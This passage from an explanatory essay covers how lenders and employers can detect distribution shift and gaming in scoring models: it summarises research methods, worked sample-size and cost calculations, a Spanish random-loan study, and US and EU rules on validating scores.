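A lender can get an answer by making an assumption, but the answer depends on which assumption it makes. Suppose the share of applicants with a late payment in the same pool rises from 20% to 24%. If the lender assumes covariate shift, each group still defaults at its old rate, so the overall default rate rises from 8% to 8.6%.

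It could instead assume that defaulters' and repayers' files each look the way they always did, and that only the default rate has changed. Statisticians call this label shift. Half of the defaulters used to have a late payment on file, compared with 17% of the repayers. For the share of all applicants with a late payment to reach 24%, the default rate would have to be about 20%. The applications fit 8.6% and 20% equally well, so repayment data are needed to tell which is right.

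### Splitting a fall in performance

Once repayment outcomes are known, a lender can investigate which kind of shift worsened its model's performance. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a fall in performance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to conditional shift.

Old and new outcomes are comparable only for kinds of people who appear in both periods. The method therefore constructs a shared population, made up mostly of people who are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of people with features x, their weight in the shared population is proportional to

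p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The calculation then goes from the old period to the new one in three steps, each changing either the mix of people or their outcomes. Suppose the lender advertises in the new city in the same year as the employer closes. This example uses the default rate for simplicity, but the method works with any measure of loss, such as the share of wrong predictions.

| Mix of people | Outcomes | Share with a late payment | Default rate | Change (points) |
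|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20% | 8.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 32% | 9.8% | +1.8, covariate |
| Shared | New | 32% | 13.2% | +3.4, conditional |
| New | New | 50% | 15.0% | +1.8, covariate |

A riskier mix of applicants accounts for 3.6 points of the seven-point rise, and the score already predicts that part correctly. The lender needs to correct its score for the other 3.4 points.

With hundreds of features, nobody can count the people with each combination. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict whether a record is old or new. The records it can't classify confidently get the most weight.

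The researchers tested the method on American census data, using a model that predicts whether somebody has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the fall to conditional shift. That was correct, because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the features, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

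In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method indicated covariate shift, and reweighting the same data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting could not correct the imbalance, so the researchers had to add data on older people.

If a lender stopped phoning employers, Cai and colleagues' method would detect a conditional shift, but it couldn't identify the missing phone calls as the cause. It also couldn't distinguish gaming from a factory closure. The method needs outcomes from both periods, so it gives no earlier warning than back-testing does.

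### Finding who is gaming

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) presents a method for detecting gaming without waiting for outcomes. Its motivating example is American health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for sicker members and some insurers report diagnoses their members don't have. The method compares agents who each supply many records. In lending, it would suit a lender that receives applications through brokers, since an individual borrower applies only a few times.

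Suppose brokers report whether each customer has savings. Each broker chooses the share d to report so as to maximise

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where d* is the true share, R is the reward for reporting more savers, and c is the cost of exaggerating. The number λ is larger for brokers who are more reluctant to game.

The lender would like to know λ but can't calculate it without d*. A broker who reports 10% may be honest or may have invented every case. Ranking brokers by their reported shares doesn't work either. If R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, a broker with λ = 10 and a true share of 5% reports 10%, while a broker with λ = 30 and a true share of 12% reports 13.7%. The second broker looks worse, even though the first invented half of the savers it reported.

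Chang and colleagues prove that a lender can still rank brokers fairly by their willingness to game. The lender uses customers with similar recorded features to estimate what each broker would have reported for the others' customers. A broker who would report more savers among the same people is more willing to game. This method ranks the brokers but doesn't measure how much they game, so the lender can't detect gaming if they all exaggerate equally.

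In simulated data with 20 agents, a lender or government that could audit seven would have caught 86% of the five worst offenders with the best version of this method, and 52% with a standard detector of unusual records. The advantage was large because the agents served very different populations. When the populations were similar, the standard detector did slightly better.

The evidence from real data is weak. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how readily they seemed to diagnose diabetes among 37,893 Medicare patients, then compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. As the researchers had expected, four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers. But only one of the five was statistically significant (0.29, p = 0.036), and 104 comparisons would produce about five such results by chance.

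The method also assumes that the records contain every relevant difference between customers, and that any remaining difference is gaming. A broker who asks better questions could therefore look like a cheat. Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits before anyone acts on the results.

### Measuring a model's effect on its own data

A failure counts as a Goodhart effect only if the use of the score caused it. The usual drift detectors can't establish whether it did, but several recent methods use experiments to test this.

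Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a detector called CheckerBoard. It decides a sample of cases by a fixed pattern instead of using the model, and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. For two months, a lender might accept everyone in the sample with more than ten years of credit history and reject the rest, then do the opposite for the next two. If applicants with long histories become more common whenever the lender accepts them, its decisions are causing the increase, because an outside cause such as a recession wouldn't follow the lender's timetable. People may, for example, be buying places on old accounts.

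Researchers have so far tested CheckerBoard only on simulated effects. In simulations with no effect, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the significance threshold was 1%. The published version also sorts cases by whether the forced decision was right, which a lender can't know for people it rejects.

CheckerBoard tests whether decisions change who applies, while *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tests whether they change what happens to people afterwards. The second test assigns predictions at random before deployment, then compares outcomes. For example, a lender could treat a random half of similar borrowers as risky and charge them more. If 15% of that half default and 10% of the other half do, the "risky" label caused a third of the defaults in the half that received it.

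They also derive how many people each half needs:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two default rates and d is the difference between them. For 10% and 15%, this gives 336. At that size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so about half of such experiments would miss it. The simple version of the test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If higher rates ruin some borrowers and make others more careful, the two effects could cancel out.

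A lender that keeps retraining also has trouble knowing how precise its latest model is. Each new model contains error from its own limited sample and inherits error from the previous model, which helped determine who was in that sample. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out the statistics in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended them in a longer paper with the same main title.

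Suppose that in the earlier example of retraining on the length of credit histories, each extra point of weight reduces the true difference by 0.9 points, and each round's sample has a standard error of 1 point. The variance of the error is 1 in the first round, 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81 in the second, and eventually settles at 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3, which gives a true standard error of 2.3 points. If a lender considered only its latest sample, its "95%" interval would contain the stable weight about 61% of the time.

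The lender has to know the 0.9 to calculate a correct interval. Gao and colleagues estimate it by deliberately changing the model slightly and measuring how the data respond. They tested this on simulated and partly simulated data and on a system that routes questions between language models, but not on loans. A lender would need repayment outcomes from every round, so each round would take a year or more.

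### Accepting some applicants at random

A simpler experiment uses the model to decide most cases and exempts a few people at random. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on predictions that alter outcomes, calls the exempt group a hold-out set. For a lender, the hold-out set is a random sample of applicants who get a loan regardless of their score.

Lending to a sample of applicants the lender would normally reject directly tests whether the score is right about them. No loan officer chooses the sample, so the result doesn't depend on a guess about an officer's hunches. The test is no faster than back-testing because the loans take just as long to mature. It also adds little above the cutoff, where the lender already sees repayments.

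The number of loans depends on the size of the change the lender wants to detect. Suppose people just below its cutoff defaulted at a rate of 10% when it last checked, and the lender wants to know whether the rate is now 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

people in each of the two samples, about twice as many as the 336 above. Smaller changes cost far more to detect. Telling 10% from 11% takes nearly 15,000 people in each.

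If the lender makes £100 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. At 10% it loses an average of £10 a loan, and at 15% it loses £65. The two samples of 680 loans cost it £6,800 and £44,200, or £51,000 in all.

The lender has spent that money to learn that people it already rejects have become riskier, which hardly changes its decisions. The test is worth the money when it shows that these people have become safer. If their default rate had fallen to 5%, each of those applicants would have earned the lender £45, and it might have been turning away thousands of them a year.

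Lenders can limit the cost of accepting applicants below the cutoff. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how far below the cutoff a lender goes and how often it accepts someone there. With these limits, the lender still doesn't learn whether applicants far below the cutoff would repay. The paper also shows, in a model, that a lender that never accepts anyone below the cutoff can end up with a cutoff that is too high.

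*JUBILEE* (2026) reports simulations of debt collection from a million borrowers, in which making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's performance score by about 0.5%. That is encouraging, but the simulations didn't measure the full effect on cash collected, and a badly chosen reminder costs much less than a bad loan.

### Random loans at a Spanish microlender

Few researchers have had access to randomly approved loans. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues worked with Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

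The random loans went bad 66% of the time, compared with 39% for the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo had historically approved 20–40% of applicants, so if the normal loans are typical of that period, between 73% and 84% of loans to the people it rejected would have gone bad. The company's selection was clearly useful, but its own records made its applicants look much less risky than they were.

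The researchers then trained new scores on the normal loans, estimated their accuracy in different ways, and checked the estimates against the random loans. The true chance that a score ranked a bad borrower as riskier than a good one was about 80%. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were off by 12 percentage points.

Kozodoi and colleagues' Bayesian evaluation method was off by only one point. It adds rejected applicants to the test so that the test covers the right mix of people. Their real outcomes are unknown, so the method draws an outcome for each at random, according to the risk that an existing score predicts. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

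Lenders that grant no loans at random could also use this method, but it would detect conditional shift poorly. If rejected applicants had become riskier since the lender built the old score, the imputed outcomes would still reflect the old risk.

Better testing helped more than better reject inference. The best reject inference method reduced the share of bad loans among the 20–40% of applicants with the best scores from 23.9% to 22.1%. Kozodoi and colleagues value that improvement at $2.97 a loan and better testing at $29.27, for an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest with half the money lost on a default.

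On the same terms, the random loans would have lost about $80 each, or $158,000 in total. A gain of $29.27 a loan would cover that loss after about 5,400 loans. These dollar figures are uncertain, because the paper also gives the gain from better testing as at most 5.67% of the amount lent, which is only about $21 on a $375 loan. The loan terms also come from American statistics, and on those terms even Monedo's normal loans would have lost money. The most useful result in the study is the gap between 39% and 66%, which doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

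### Why employers rarely hire at random

An employer could do the same by hiring some low-scoring applicants at random. If 60% of one group do well and 70% of another do, it would need about 350 people in each group to detect the difference. Most employers never hire that many people for one job.

Mistakes also cost more in hiring than in lending. A small lender can lose only a few hundred pounds on a bad loan, but a bad hire draws a salary, takes up colleagues' time and may be hard to dismiss. Applicants with better scores could fairly ask why they lost the job to a lottery, and the employer might have to justify that in court.

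A cheaper option for an employer considering a new test is to give it to all applicants, hire as before without looking at the results, and a year later compare the results with the new hires' performance. This avoids deliberately hiring people the employer expects to fail, but it covers only people who passed the old selection. An employer can also interview some low-scoring applicants at random, which takes about an hour per interview but shows only how they interview. Firms that fill thousands of similar jobs with high turnover, like those in Hoffman and colleagues' study of job tests, are the most likely to be able to afford a proper experiment.

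### What the rules require

American lenders face the most specific rule on checking scores. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In its official commentary on the regulation, as amended in July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tells lenders to revalidate scoring systems often enough to keep them statistically sound, but sets no interval. Lenders must use their own data, even if they bought the score, and adjust a system that no longer predicts risk.

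The commentary suggests checking a score by either calculating the delinquency rate in each score band or analysing population stability. A lender that did only the second would miss any change in the delinquency rate at a given score if the distribution of scores stayed the same.

The requirement is also narrow in scope, because it is only part of the definition of an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The main benefit of meeting this definition is that the system may use an applicant's age to predict risk. A system that doesn't meet it counts as judgmental and faces tighter limits on the use of age.

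In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 model risk guidance for American banks with a looser version. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and comparing predictions with outcomes. But it sets no enforceable standards, is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and leaves out generative AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scores.

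KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank's poor risk management when they connect it to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, so banks can't ignore it entirely. Because supervisors need that connection, they are most likely to criticise a bank after a model has already done some damage.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, between sexes and between racial and ethnic groups, but does not have to test whether the tool predicts job performance. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8.

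That calculation does not use job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 but no value to the employer. A tool could also stop predicting performance without its audit results changing.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring checks for divergence. Under the Act, most systems that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. Suppliers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and lenders and employers that use these systems must monitor how they operate. If a system keeps learning after its release, the supplier must also guard against biased outputs feeding back into the system's data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for credit and hiring systems until 2 December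 2027.
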